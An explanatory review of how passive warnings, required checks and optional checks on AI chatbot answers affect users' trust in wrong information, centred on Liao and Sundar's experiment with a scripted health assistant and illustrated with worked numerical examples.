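# Warnings, required checks and optional checks on AI answers: which designs lower trust in wrong information

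## The three designs, and how trust in an answer is measured

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write fluent answers that read much the same whether they are right or wrong. They run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce likely continuations of a user's words, and a likely continuation can be false. Companies and researchers have therefore added interface features that remind users to verify an answer or make them do it. Most of these features are one of three types: warnings that users can only read, checks they must make, and checks they can choose to make. Researchers study how much each type lowers trust in wrong answers and how it affects trust in right ones.

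### One wrong answer under three interfaces

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. One question was how much money asylum seekers in the UK receive to live on. Several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the tests. That figure was out of date because the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Suppose a user reads £8.86 and plans to quote it in a letter to a local newspaper.

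In the first interface, a line of small type under the answer reads "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." This is a *passive warning*, which is text or an icon that tells users an answer may be wrong, or that they should check it, but requires no action from them. The letter-writer can carry on without reading it. The line doesn't refer to the £8.86, and it also appears under every correct answer. A more specific warning, such as a mark beside a doubtful number, is still passive if the user doesn't have to respond to it.

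In the second interface, the copy button stays locked until the user has opened an official page of current rates and confirmed the figure. This is a *required check*, a step that users must complete before they can go on. The third interface has a "Check this" button beside the answer, which opens the same page. This is an *optional check*, because the user can ignore it. Source links and fold-out panels of references are also optional checks. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, tested all three designs in one experiment and calls them a cue, a forced action and a voluntary action.

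*Friction* is effort, delay or interruption that designers deliberately add to an interface. A required check always adds friction, while an optional one adds hardly any until somebody uses it. A design can also add friction without a check. In *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust in chatbots, Jaidka and Cai (2026) propose a "cooling-off period", a brief delay before the final answer appears or before the user can copy it. They suggest showing a preview of the sources during the wait, but the user doesn't have to read it.

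Some designs don't fit neatly into one group. Jaidka and Cai also propose "engagement gates", which ask users to evaluate an answer in one way, such as rating their confidence, before they copy it. They say users must be able to skip these gates, to protect their autonomy. In practice, a check is required only if the user cannot continue without doing it, so a gate with a skip button is optional, at least for users who notice the button, even though it looks like a required check.

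A user can also complete a required check without catching the error. £8.86 was once the right figure, so a user who lands on a page from before June 2025 will see the wrong answer confirmed. Another user may open the correct page and tick the box without looking at the number.

### How often AI answers are wrong

Professional journalists graded more than 3,000 AI answers about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, released in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue, and a fifth had major accuracy issues, such as invented or outdated information. The first figure also includes poor sourcing and missing context, so the second better measures how often answers are wrong.

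These rates have been falling. When the EBU compared the BBC's results with those from the BBC's own earlier study, the share of answers with a significant issue had dropped from 51% to 37%. The rate also depends heavily on what the testers ask. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten provably false claims from the news, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. Because it used only known falsehoods, this stress test is a poor guide to ordinary questions. In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims reports lower error rates for the AI summaries above Google's search results. On a standard set of factual questions, the summaries were 85% accurate in October 2025 and 91% accurate in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. An AI system graded the answers, and Google objected that the questions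 did not resemble real searches.

Users still need to check answers as error rates fall, but they may find it harder to keep checking, since someone who has seen nine good answers in a row has little reason to suspect the tenth. The look of an answer does not help much either. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. It graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding needs to be repeated independently.

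### What researchers measure

Studies of these designs often report an effect on "trust", but the word covers several different measurements, and a design can change one without changing another.

| Measure | What the researcher records | With the £8.86 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The user's stated belief that the chatbot or the answer is dependable, usually on a rating scale | "I can depend on this chatbot": 6 out of 7 |
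| Credibility rating | How accurate or believable the user finds this piece of information | "This figure is accurate": 5 out of 7 |
| Intention to check | What the user expects to do | "I would look this up before using it" |
| Actual checking | Clicks, searches, time spent on a source | The user opens the page of current rates, or doesn't |
| Reliance | What the user does with the answer | £8.86 goes into the letter |
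| Discernment | Belief in true answers minus belief in false ones | One answer is not enough to measure it |

The letter with £8.86 in it is a case of *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong AI answer. Rejecting a right answer is the opposite mistake, and it matters as much to anyone who wants the tool to be useful. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, note that researchers often define appropriate reliance by behaviour, as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. They also point out that this definition doesn't separate people who accept a correct answer after looking at the evidence from people who accept it because the interface encouraged deference. The two groups look identical in the data, although the second will presumably accept the next wrong answer too.

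Authors define trust differently, and the definition can change a study's result. Jaidka and Cai define it as a willingness to accept and act on a chatbot's answers without independent verification. By that definition, a user who starts checking answers trusts the chatbot less, whatever she finds. But if she checks five answers and finds them all correct, she might give the chatbot a higher score on a rating scale than before. Jaidka and Cai also cite an earlier warning that studies of AI-assisted decisions often measure trust in ways that do not match their own definitions, so it helps to look at the question participants answered.

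People rely on systems they say they distrust. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds reported using AI regularly, while fewer than half were willing to trust it. They read this as a sign that convenience drives heavy use more than confidence does. If so, a warning could lower everybody's trust score without changing their behaviour.

People can also become more confident while their judgment gets worse, so a study that measures only confidence and perceived credibility can miss the harm. Jaidka and Cai describe a preregistered experiment (one with an analysis plan published in advance) in the United States and India, in which people explored political information through either a chatbot or a static list of results. The chatbot groups reported more confidence and larger gains in knowledge. Yet people whose chatbot used a search system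 built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became less accurate at telling misinformation from fact. They also rated the material it retrieved as no less credible than a conventional news aggregator's, although it was demonstrably less relevant and more controversial.

Reliance on a wrong answer can also fall while trust in the system stays the same. A required check might lead the letter-writer to correct the figure to £9.95 while her opinion of the chatbot stays as high as before. That would be a good outcome for a designer worried about false information in the newspaper, though it would count as a failure on a trust questionnaire.

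### Why the true answers have to be in the study

In a hypothetical example, users read a mix of true and false chatbot answers and say which ones they believe. Without a prompt to check the answers, they believe 80% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. *Discernment* is the difference between those two figures, here 20 percentage points. When the designer adds a prompt, belief in the false answers falls to 45%. On its own, that 15-point fall looks like a success.

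If belief in the true answers has also fallen, from 80% to 65%, the gap is still 20 points, and users have only become more suspicious of all answers. If belief in the true answers has stayed at 80%, the gap has grown to 35 points, and users have become better at telling true answers from false ones. The last two columns of the table show the share of answers that users judge correctly, by believing a true one or disbelieving a false one.

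| Illustrative case | Belief in true answers | Belief in false answers | Discernment | Judged correctly if 1 in 5 answers is false | Judged correctly if half are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 72% | 60% |
| Users more suspicious | 65% | 45% | 20 points | 63% | 60% |
| Users better at telling | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 75% | 67.5% |

When one answer in five is false, roughly the EBU's figure for answers with major accuracy issues, general suspicion makes users wrong more often than no prompt would. They reject some false answers they would have believed, but they also reject a larger number of true ones. When half the answers are false, the two effects cancel out, and when most are false, general suspicion makes users wrong less often. A prompt that leaves discernment unchanged can therefore harm or help users, depending on how accurate the chatbot is.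 As chatbots become more accurate, indiscriminate doubt does more harm.

This is a problem for the general warning line, which reads the same under every answer and so cannot help users doubt the wrong ones in particular unless it also leads them to check. It is also a problem for experiments that show participants only false answers, because their data cannot show which of the last two rows of the table a drop in belief belongs to.

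### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can show what large numbers of people say they think and do. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarises one, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026. In that survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news said they trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of those who don't. Using chatbots may have increased people's trust, or people who already trusted them may have started using them sooner. A survey taken at one moment can't show which, and it also relies on people describing their habits accurately.

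Records of behaviour, such as click logs and eye-tracking, do not rely on people's descriptions of what they do. A tracking study of 900 American adults, cited by Jaidka and Cai, found that users clicked a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits. But a log does not record whether users believed the answer. Someone who did not click may have accepted the answer without question, already known it, or checked it in a way the log did not capture. Most logs also have no comparison group, so they can show that people ignore a link but not what would have happened without it.

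Randomised experiments supply that comparison. They assign the warning at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the design. With an optional check, the experiment randomises who gets the "Check this" button, but users decide whether to press it. Those who press it may have doubted the answer from the start, so comparing them with those who don't has the same problem as the survey. Comparing everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. Participants in a study also probably read more carefully, and have less at stake in the answer, than people with a real task, such as finishing a letter.

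Theory offers predictions and explanations. Jaidka and Cai set out eight testable propositions about which interventions should help which users. Researchers can use such propositions to decide what to test, but not to estimate how large an effect to expect. Theory is especially useful when an experiment finds no effect, because it can suggest why. Users may not have noticed the warning, or they may have read it, agreed with it and carried on, and each case would need a different remedy.

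## Theory: why a warning might work, and why an ignored one might not

A warning under a chatbot's answer can fail at several points before it changes what the user does. Computer security researchers use the Communication–Human Information Processing model, which lists these points, to work out why people click past alerts about viruses and fake websites. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, summarise its five stages: people must notice the warning, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to heed it, and then behave as intended.

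### From the screen to the decision

According to prominence-interpretation theory, which covers the early stages, an element on a page can affect judgments of credibility only if users first notice it and then evaluate it. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* (Cho and Lim, 2026) applies the theory to the source links in chatbot answers. The letter-writer wants to know how much asylum seekers receive, so she looks for the figure, copies £8.86 and never looks at the line "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The line has no effect on her, and better wording would not change that.

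If she does notice the line, she may understand the words but take them for a legal notice that protects the company, or assume that they concern hard questions and not a simple benefit rate. She also has to believe that the warning applies to this figure, and the line gives her no particular reason to. Even if she doubts the £8.86, she will act on that doubt only if the effort seems worthwhile.

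People can doubt an answer without checking it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a June 2026 research review that separates four behaviours: doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully, and changing what one does. Most of the studies in the review measured reliance. They more often treated scepticism and verification as goals than as outcomes to measure, so it is hard to tell at which step an unsuccessful warning failed.

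Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose 60% of users notice a warning, 80% of those understand it, half of those believe it applies to the answer they are reading, and half of those check the answer. Only 12% of users would check (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the designer made the warning so large that everyone noticed it, the share would rise to 20%. Most users would still not check, because larger type doesn't help them understand the warning, believe it applies or act on it.

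Repetition can weaken a warning further through *habituation*, the gradual loss of response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A warning under every answer encourages habituation because most answers are right and skipping the warning usually does no harm. One participant whom Kaiser and colleagues interviewed about a full-page warning said they would "probably turn it off in the settings" if it appeared often.

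Users who have met many false alarms still see a warning but don't believe it, whereas habituated users stop seeing it. Seven participants in the same interviews said they distrusted browser warnings because of earlier false alarms or overly strict site blockers, for example at school. Designers can counter habituation by changing a warning's look or position, but that won't restore users' belief in a warning that is usually wrong.

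Repetition doesn't always weaken a message, though. Kaiser and colleagues cite an experiment in which fact-checkers' labels made false stories seem less accurate only after repeated exposure. Perhaps people needed several encounters to learn what the label meant. But those labels marked particular stories, so people could learn more from them than from a line under every answer.

### Cues and actions: the HAII-TIME model

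The stages describe how a warning gets through to a user, but not what kind of effect it then has. To explain the effect, chatbot researchers often use the HAII-TIME model, which Sundar set out in *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020). The model extends an earlier theory, the Theory of Interactive Media Effects (TIME), to human–AI interaction (HAII).

The model belongs to a family of dual-process theories. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) explains their shared idea that people sometimes weigh the content of a message carefully and sometimes rely on mental shortcuts, or heuristics, triggered by cues in the interface. For example, a display of other users' endorsements can trigger the shortcut that something popular must be good.

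In HAII-TIME, an interface feature can influence people by two routes. On the *cue route*, users see the feature and draw a conclusion from its presence. On the *action route*, they use it, and the experience shapes their judgment. For example, a "Check this" button works by the cue route when the letter-writer sees it and thinks "they let you check things here", and by the action route when she presses it and finds £9.95 on the official page.

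Many of the shortcuts on the cue route are beliefs about machines in general. *Machine heuristic* defines one such shortcut and develops a scale to measure it in three studies with 1,129 participants. It starts from the long-standing assumption that machines perform better than people. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* describes both a *positive machine heuristic*, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and a *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that they cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments. Someone who applies the positive heuristic to the £8.86 figure thinks that computers are good with numbers. Under the negative heuristic, a user may distrust a chatbot's advice about a quarrel but not necessarily its figure for a benefit rate.

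A passive warning can act only as a cue, because it gives the user nothing to do. If it works, it should work by weakening the positive heuristic or strengthening the negative one, and both are beliefs about machines in general. Under this model, there is therefore little reason to expect a general warning alone to help users tell correct answers from wrong ones.

For a user who never presses it, the button is also just a cue. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that users can have a verification button, a source panel or a display of uncertainty available without using it. If the letter-writer doesn't press the button, she learns nothing new about the £8.86. Seeing it may remind her that answers can be wrong, but it may also reassure her, since a company that offers a check seems to have little to hide. The model does not predict which will happen. *From Affordance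 Cues to Satisfaction*, a work in progress on ChatGPT at work, argues that the same cue can trigger both positive and negative beliefs about machines.

An experiment cited by Cho and Lim offers some evidence for reassurance. Adding citations to chatbot answers raised trust even when the citations were random and irrelevant, while people who checked the citations reported lower trust. The second finding is only an association, but it fits the idea that a feature can raise trust if people ignore it and lower trust if they use it.

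This matters for the effect of assignment, the average difference between everyone who gets a button and everyone who doesn't. That effect combines the effect on users who press the button with the effect on users who only see it, each weighted by the share of users in that group. Suppose pressing the button lowers belief in a wrong answer by 20 percentage points, and 10% of users press it. If the button does nothing for everyone else, average belief falls by 2 points. If seeing the button reassures the other 90% enough to raise their belief by 3 points, average belief rises by 0.7 points, even though the check works very well for those who use it.

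Every user who continues past a required check has taken the action route. But *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) describes that route as involving active engagement and volitional control, and a user who has to click through a step has little control over it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also notes that an interface can require an action without making users feel that the resulting judgment is their own. HAII-TIME therefore leaves open whether, among users who complete a check, a required one should work as well as one they chose. Liao and Sundar used the model to design their comparison, and found that acting on a check lowered the perceived credibility of false information.

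### When a check is worth the trouble

Why would someone who has noticed a warning and agrees with it still not check? A simple cost model gives one answer. A user checks when

(believed chance of error) × (loss if wrong) × (chance the check finds the error) > cost of checking.

The left side is what the user can expect to save by checking. The amounts in the following table are invented, and pounds represent time, effort and embarrassment.

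| Illustrative case | Believed chance of error | Loss if wrong | Chance the check finds it | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the newspaper, no warning | 5% | £20 | 80% | £0.80 | £1.00 | No |
| Same letter, warning doubles her doubt | 10% | £20 | 80% | £1.60 | £1.00 | Yes |
| Same letter, no warning, a link to the official rates | 5% | £20 | 80% | £0.80 | £0.20 | Yes |
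| Idle curiosity, with the warning | 10% | £2 | 80% | £0.16 | £1.00 | No |
| Letter, with the warning, but she can only ask the chatbot again | 10% | £20 | 10% | £0.20 | £0.30 | No |

The warning changes only how likely the user thinks an error is. That is enough to make someone check if they were already close to doing so, but it has no effect on someone with little at stake. A good link can prompt the same check without increasing doubt, because it makes checking easier. Ignoring a warning isn't always careless. By her own estimates, the curious user would spend £1 on checking to save 16p, so she is right not to check.

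People sometimes check an AI answer in a way that has almost no chance of exposing an error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American court case that Karnatak and colleagues analyse, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When others questioned the decisions, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were.

Checking can also take too much work. Karnatak and colleagues discuss an evaluation of three legal research tools that gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of those answers cited a real case that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can dismiss an invented case as soon as a search fails to find it, but to catch a misused one she has to read the ruling, work out which parts are binding and compare them with the answer. A source link under the claim saves her only the search for the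 ruling.

Jaidka and Cai sort users similarly, by their ability and motivation to verify an answer. Ability corresponds roughly to the last two terms of the model, and motivation to the first two. They also argue that source links and similar features "wait for the user to act", and that the people most likely to misjudge a chatbot are the least likely to use these features. In the model, someone who thinks a chatbot is almost never wrong expects almost no benefit from checking, even though she may be the person who would benefit most.

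People don't do these sums in their heads, and the model leaves out habit and attention. It also counts only the loss that users care about. If the newspaper prints £8.86, thousands of readers may get a wrong figure, and the letter-writer bears only part of that harm. This is a reason to require a check when an answer will reach other people. But a required check costs the user £1 each time, whether or not it is worth it. If only 1% of answers were wrong, she would spend £1 to save an average of 16p.

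### A constant warning and a selective flag

The model depends on how likely the user thinks an error is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a warning should change that belief. The belief should change only to the extent that warnings appear at different rates on wrong and correct answers. The numbers here are again illustrative.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a general warning appears under every answer. Because the warning appears under right and wrong answers alike, reading it doesn't change the chance that the letter-writer's answer is wrong, which is 10% both before and after.

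Suppose the designer replaces the general warning with a flag that appears on 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. It marks 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. A flagged answer then has about a 44% chance of being wrong (70 out of 160), compared with about 3.6% for an unflagged one (30 out of 840). For the letter-writer in the table, the flag raises the expected saving from a check to about £7, well above the cost of the check.

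A general warning could still help, because the calculation assumes that the user already knows the error rate is 10%. If she thinks it is 2% and the warning teaches her the true rate, her expected saving from a check in the letter example would rise from 32p to £1.60. The warning would then change what she does, whether a particular answer is right or wrong.

This reply is strongest for new users. Once a user's estimate of the error rate is about right, the warning can only remind her of what she knows. "AI can make mistakes" also contains no number, so a user who thinks 2% of answers are wrong can agree with it and keep her estimate. And many people may already know that AI makes mistakes. Jaidka and Cai cite a study of more than 81,000 people in 159 countries in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

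The selective flag also raises many false alarms. In the example, 90 of the 160 flagged answers are right. A user who checks them will mostly find nothing wrong and may conclude that the flag is useless, even though a flagged answer is more than four times as likely to be wrong as the average answer. The share of false alarms grows as chatbots improve. With the same flag and an error rate of 5%, about 73% of flagged answers would be right.

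Users may also read too much into the absence of a flag. Kaiser and colleagues describe an *implied truth effect*, which an earlier experiment found with news headlines. When some headlines carried a fact-check warning, participants judged the others to be more accurate. In this example, some extra confidence is justified because an unflagged answer is less likely to be wrong. But 30 of the 100 wrong answers carry no flag, and a user who treats every unflagged answer as verified will accept all 30.

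### An early test on web pages

Before chatbots became popular, Kaiser and colleagues tested some of these mechanisms in the laboratory, using two kinds of warnings about websites that spread disinformation. A *contextual warning* was passive. It appeared beside a search result and required no action. An *interstitial warning* filled the screen after the user clicked the result, and the user had to go back or click through it. An interstitial adds friction, but it isn't a required check, because the user can get past it without verifying anything.

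Forty students played the part of a researcher looking up four facts on Google. For each fact, the experimenters named two websites that had the answer, asked the students to start with the first, and let them switch for any reason. For two of the four facts, a warning appeared on the first site. Half of the students got the contextual warning both times, and the other half got the interstitial one.

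| Laboratory result | Contextual warning | Interstitial warning |
|---|---|---|
| Continued to the page despite the warning | 33 of 40 encounters | 18 of 40 encounters |
| Visited the other website | 11 of 40 encounters | 23 of 40 encounters |
| Understood that the warning was about disinformation | 7 of 20 students | 12 of 20 students |

The contextual warning mostly failed at the early stages. Four students didn't notice it, and nine saw the icon but not the text. The 13 who didn't realise that it was a disinformation warning all continued to the page both times. Everyone noticed the interstitial, but seven students mistook it for a warning about a virus or some other threat. They quickly went back, as the designers wanted, but without reading it.

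Students who understood their warning visited the other site in 21 of 38 encounters, compared with 13 of 42 for those who didn't. This comparison can't separate the effect of understanding from that of interruption, because 12 of the 19 students who understood had seen the interstitial, which was also harder to get past.

In the second study, Kaiser and colleagues looked at the reasons more directly. They recruited 238 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them interstitials in a simulated search engine. Four of the eight designs explained the problem in black text on a white background, and the other four were meant to frighten people, with white text on red. The starkest showed a skull and the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous." After each warning, participants answered questions about what it meant and whether they feared the site would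 harm them.

Overall, the warnings had a very large effect, with participants visiting another source in 86% of rounds with a warning and 19% of rounds without one. The content of the warning seemed to make little difference. On a scale from −2 to 2 for how well participants understood the warning's purpose, the skull scored −1.94 among political liberals and the clearest design scored 1.41, but liberals visited another source 85% of the time after the skull and 87% after the clearest design. How frightening the warning was also seemed to matter little. Liberals visited another source 85% of the time after the design that frightened them most and 82% after the one that frightened them least. Conservatives showed no reliable differences either.

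If neither comprehension nor fear of harm explained the change, the most likely remaining cause was friction, meaning that going back was easier than reading the warning, deciding whether to believe it and clicking through. Some students in the laboratory had described going back for this reason. Kaiser and colleagues saw a possible dilemma, since a platform might steer people away from a website by annoying them while claiming to inform them.

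Friction is only a possible explanation, however. All eight designs in the second study interrupted the user, so there was no version without friction for comparison. Some groups were small, with as few as 10 encounters for one design among conservatives, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. The two explanations also overlapped. The skull warning was both the least informative design and, for liberals, the most frightening, so fear may have made up for its lack of information. Kaiser and colleagues call the results on comprehension and harm inconclusive.

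The large effect also offers only limited encouragement for chatbot warnings. The study recorded which pages people visited, not what they believed. The pages behind the warnings were real news articles with the correct answer, so people who turned back were not telling good information from bad. They could also find the same answer in other results a click or two away, so avoiding the warning took little effort. The letter-writer has only one answer and no other results to choose from. If an interruption annoys her, the easiest response may be to dismiss it and keep the £8.86.

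### Friction that rises with the risk of error

Karnatak and colleagues argue that friction is justified only when it is in proportion to a real risk, and not as a general nudge. This would rule out adding it to every answer, even if friction changes behaviour whatever a warning says. They propose *calibrated friction*, in which the interface should let users move quickly when the evidence behind an answer is strong and little depends on it. When the evidence is thin or contradictory, or a mistake would be serious, the interface should slow them down by asking them to open a source or confirm before acting.

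In the Bayes example, checking every answer interrupts users 1,000 times to cover 100 wrong answers, or ten interruptions for each. Checking only flagged answers interrupts them 160 times and covers 70 wrong answers, or about 2.3 interruptions for each. Fewer interruptions should also mean less habituation, but the other 30 wrong answers pass without a check. That is probably acceptable in a tool for choosing films, but probably not in one for choosing drug doses.

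Karnatak and colleagues describe a signal that became more useful as it became rarer. AVA-AI, an assistant for policy and development research, declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions when it had only about 50 reports to draw on, and users took its refusals as a sign that it wasn't very good. After its library had grown to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking. AVA-AI had also become a better tool in the meantime, so the rarity of refusals may not fully explain the change.

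Whether the friction works depends heavily on the signal that triggers it. Karnatak and colleagues suggest using the quality of the documents the system retrieves, the agreement between its sources, or *semantic uncertainty*, which measures how much an answer's meaning varies when the model generates it several times. They advise against using the chatbot's own statements of confidence, which tend to be high whether or not the answer is right.

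More friction can also increase trust in a wrong answer if it directs users to misleading evidence. Karnatak and colleagues use the term *misinformed deference* for cases where users pay careful attention to a misleading sign of reliability, such as an unsuitable citation or a badly calibrated confidence score. These users are already taking their time, so a prompt to look again at the same citation may only strengthen their belief. The interruption has to lead them to evidence that could show the answer is wrong.

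Calibrated friction is so far an untested design proposal. Karnatak and colleagues support it with an experiment on cognitive forcing functions (steps that make people think before they accept advice), but that experiment did not vary friction with the reliability of each answer. The signal for when to add friction may also be hard to get right. In the £8.86 example, if the model gives the old figure every time, semantic uncertainty will be low and no prompt will appear. Checking for disagreement between sources is more likely to catch the error, if the system retrieves at least one page with the current rate.

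## One experiment with all three designs

Liao and Sundar compared a passive warning, a required check and an optional check in the same chatbot, along with a version that had none of the three. They tested every design on the same false health information, which avoided a problem with comparing designs across studies, where the topics, errors and participants also differ. Their preregistered online experiment had 477 participants and appeared in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in 2026.

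### A health assistant that gave false answers

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a press release from Sundar's university, Penn State, describes the task. The researchers told participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt from a set of samples, and the assistant gave incorrect information, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Liao calls some of the claims ridiculous.

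According to a report in the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the assistant was named Aida, the participants were American adults aged 18 to 77, and each false claim stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. The researchers said that Aida used ChatGPT's technology, but they had scripted the conversation in advance. The script let them control the errors, whereas a live chatbot might have made a mistake with one participant and not with the next. It also kept participants from talking freely to Aida, which they could have done with a real chatbot.

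Some participants got a highly conversational Aida, which greeted them, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and typed out its answers letter by letter. Others got a plainer version. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help you* describes its replies as instant and impersonal. Both versions came with one of four checking conditions.

| Condition | Liao and Sundar's name for it | What the participant met |
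|---|---|---|
| No check | Absence | Only the answer |
| Passive warning | Cue | A small icon warning that the information may be incorrect |
| Required check | Forced action | A button the participant had to click to go on |
| Optional check | Voluntary action | A button the participant could click or ignore |

Two styles and four conditions make eight versions, and each participant saw only one. About 60 people saw each version, so each row of the table covers about 120 people.

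The button opened a page where participants could confirm whether evidence supported Aida's answer. Liao and Sundar modelled it on how human fact-checkers work. Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted Aida, how believable its answers were, and how human or mechanical it seemed. They didn't have to use the advice for anything, so the ratings can't show how often they would have relied on it.

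McVerry and Век describe the cue differently. McVerry describes a warning icon, but Век says participants in this condition saw a "check this information" button that didn't work. The table follows McVerry, whose account is probably more reliable because he interviewed both researchers. The difference matters because users could take a warning icon as a sign that the answer may be wrong, and draw the opposite conclusion from a button that appears to let them check it.

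### Why the conversational version earned more trust

Participants trusted the conversational version of Aida more than the plain one, even though both gave false information. Participants did not choose their version, so differences in their character or habits are unlikely to explain this result.

The experiment can't show which part of the style raised trust, since the greetings, the memory and the typing effect were tested together. A company that wanted to keep the friendly tone without the extra trust would not know what to remove. The typing effect might have raised trust for a reason unrelated to friendliness, such as making people read more slowly.

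In the journal abstract, Liao and Sundar attribute the extra trust to the negative machine heuristic, which they define as including the belief that machines can't detect emotions. The conversational Aida made this belief less active, and participants who held it less strongly trusted her answers more. Век reports that the style raised trust by making Aida seem less like a machine, not by making her seem more accurate or objective.

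This result is slightly odd, because whether ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy is a factual question, and a belief that machines lack feeling shouldn't have much bearing on it. Perhaps people see health advice as personal and want judgment as well as facts. Or the belief may have little effect on trust. Someone who enjoyed the chat might describe Aida as both warm and trustworthy, without either opinion causing the other. The researchers varied the style but only measured the belief, so the evidence that the style raised trust is stronger than the evidence for how it did so.

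In an earlier version of the abstract, presented at the International Communication Association's 2025 conference, Liao and Sundar gave a different explanation. They wrote that conversational style strengthened the *social presence heuristic*, a shortcut people use when a machine feels like somebody to talk to. They did not mention the negative machine heuristic. The sample size and design were the same, so the two abstracts almost certainly describe the same data.

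The explanations are compatible, because an assistant that feels more like a person presumably also feels less mechanical. Researchers often measure several beliefs that might explain an effect, and these may overlap so much that changing the statistical model changes which belief appears to explain it. Still, the change in explanation is a reason to be cautious about the mechanism. Preregistration is reassuring only if the researchers specified the same belief in their registered plan as in the final paper, and neither abstract includes that detail.

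The two versions agree better on checking. According to the conference abstract, acting on the check weakened the *positive* machine heuristic, the belief that machines are accurate, along with a "Magical AI heuristic", presumably a belief that AI has almost magical powers. In Век's account of the published paper, the main effect of checking was also the loss of an illusion of accuracy. So it seems that friendliness made Aida seem less robotic, while checking made her seem less accurate.

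If style and checking affect trust through different beliefs, a check may not undo the effect of the style. Sundar calls verification "a useful antidote to the conversational persuasiveness" of generative AI, but an antidote in the strict sense would shrink the extra trust that the conversational style produces. Suppose that, without a check, people rate their trust in the conversational Aida at 5.2 out of 7 and in the plain one at 4.8. If a check lowers both ratings by 0.5, to 4.7 and 4.3, people still trust the conversational Aida more by the same 0.4 points.

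The experiment tested every style with every check, so it could in principle tell these cases apart, but it had too few participants to do so well. With 60 participants per version, the 95% margin of error on the change in Aida's advantage from no check to a required check is about half a standard deviation either way, twice the margin for the average effect of the required check. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The journal abstract gives no separate result for this change.

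### What happened with and without a click

Век reports that trust was almost the same with the passive cue as with no check at all. People who used the check rated the information as much less credible, and this was associated with lower trust in Aida. In the optional condition, 61 of 122 people clicked, according to Век, while McVerry puts the share at "nearly half".

Liao and Sundar's abstract gives the direction of these effects, but neither it nor the press accounts give their size. The group sizes still allow a rough estimate of precision. A comparison of two groups of 120 people has a 95% margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, a plausible guess, the margin would be about a third of a point. "Almost the same" therefore rules out a large effect of the cue, but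 the experiment could have missed a small one.

The trust ratings also can't show at which stage the cue failed. Participants had about eight seconds with each false claim, so some may never have looked at a small icon beside it.

Uptake was 61 clicks from 122 people, so the true share among similar participants could reasonably lie anywhere between 41% and 59%. Uptake could be very different outside the experiment. People who believe they are testing a new product may press its buttons to see what they do, and a claim that ginger beats chemotherapy is more likely to prompt a check than a plausible but outdated benefit rate such as £8.86. On the other hand, participants had no illness to treat with Aida's advice, so they had less reason to check than a worried patient would.

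### Why clickers and non-clickers are hard to compare

McVerry writes that trust decreased only for users who clicked. Participants in the optional condition chose whether to click, and people who already doubted Aida had more reason to, so this result doesn't establish that the button lowers trust or that getting more people to press it would help.

In an invented example, a chatbot gives a wrong answer and users rate their trust from 1 to 7. Of the users who get an optional check, 70% never click it, and they rate their trust at 5.0. The other 30% are more sceptical and would have given 4.0 even without the check. They click it, see that the answer is wrong and give 3.5.

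| Illustrative case | The 70% who never click | The 30% who click | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the button | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.70 |
| With the button | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.55 |
| Change caused by the button | 0 | −0.5 | −0.15 |

With the button in place, clickers rate their trust 1.5 points lower than non-clickers. Clicking causes only 0.5 points of that difference. The two groups already differed by 1.0 point before anyone saw the button, so clickers would rate their trust a point lower even if the check did nothing. Comparing clickers with everyone who had no button gives a difference of 1.2 points, still more than double the true effect of 0.5.

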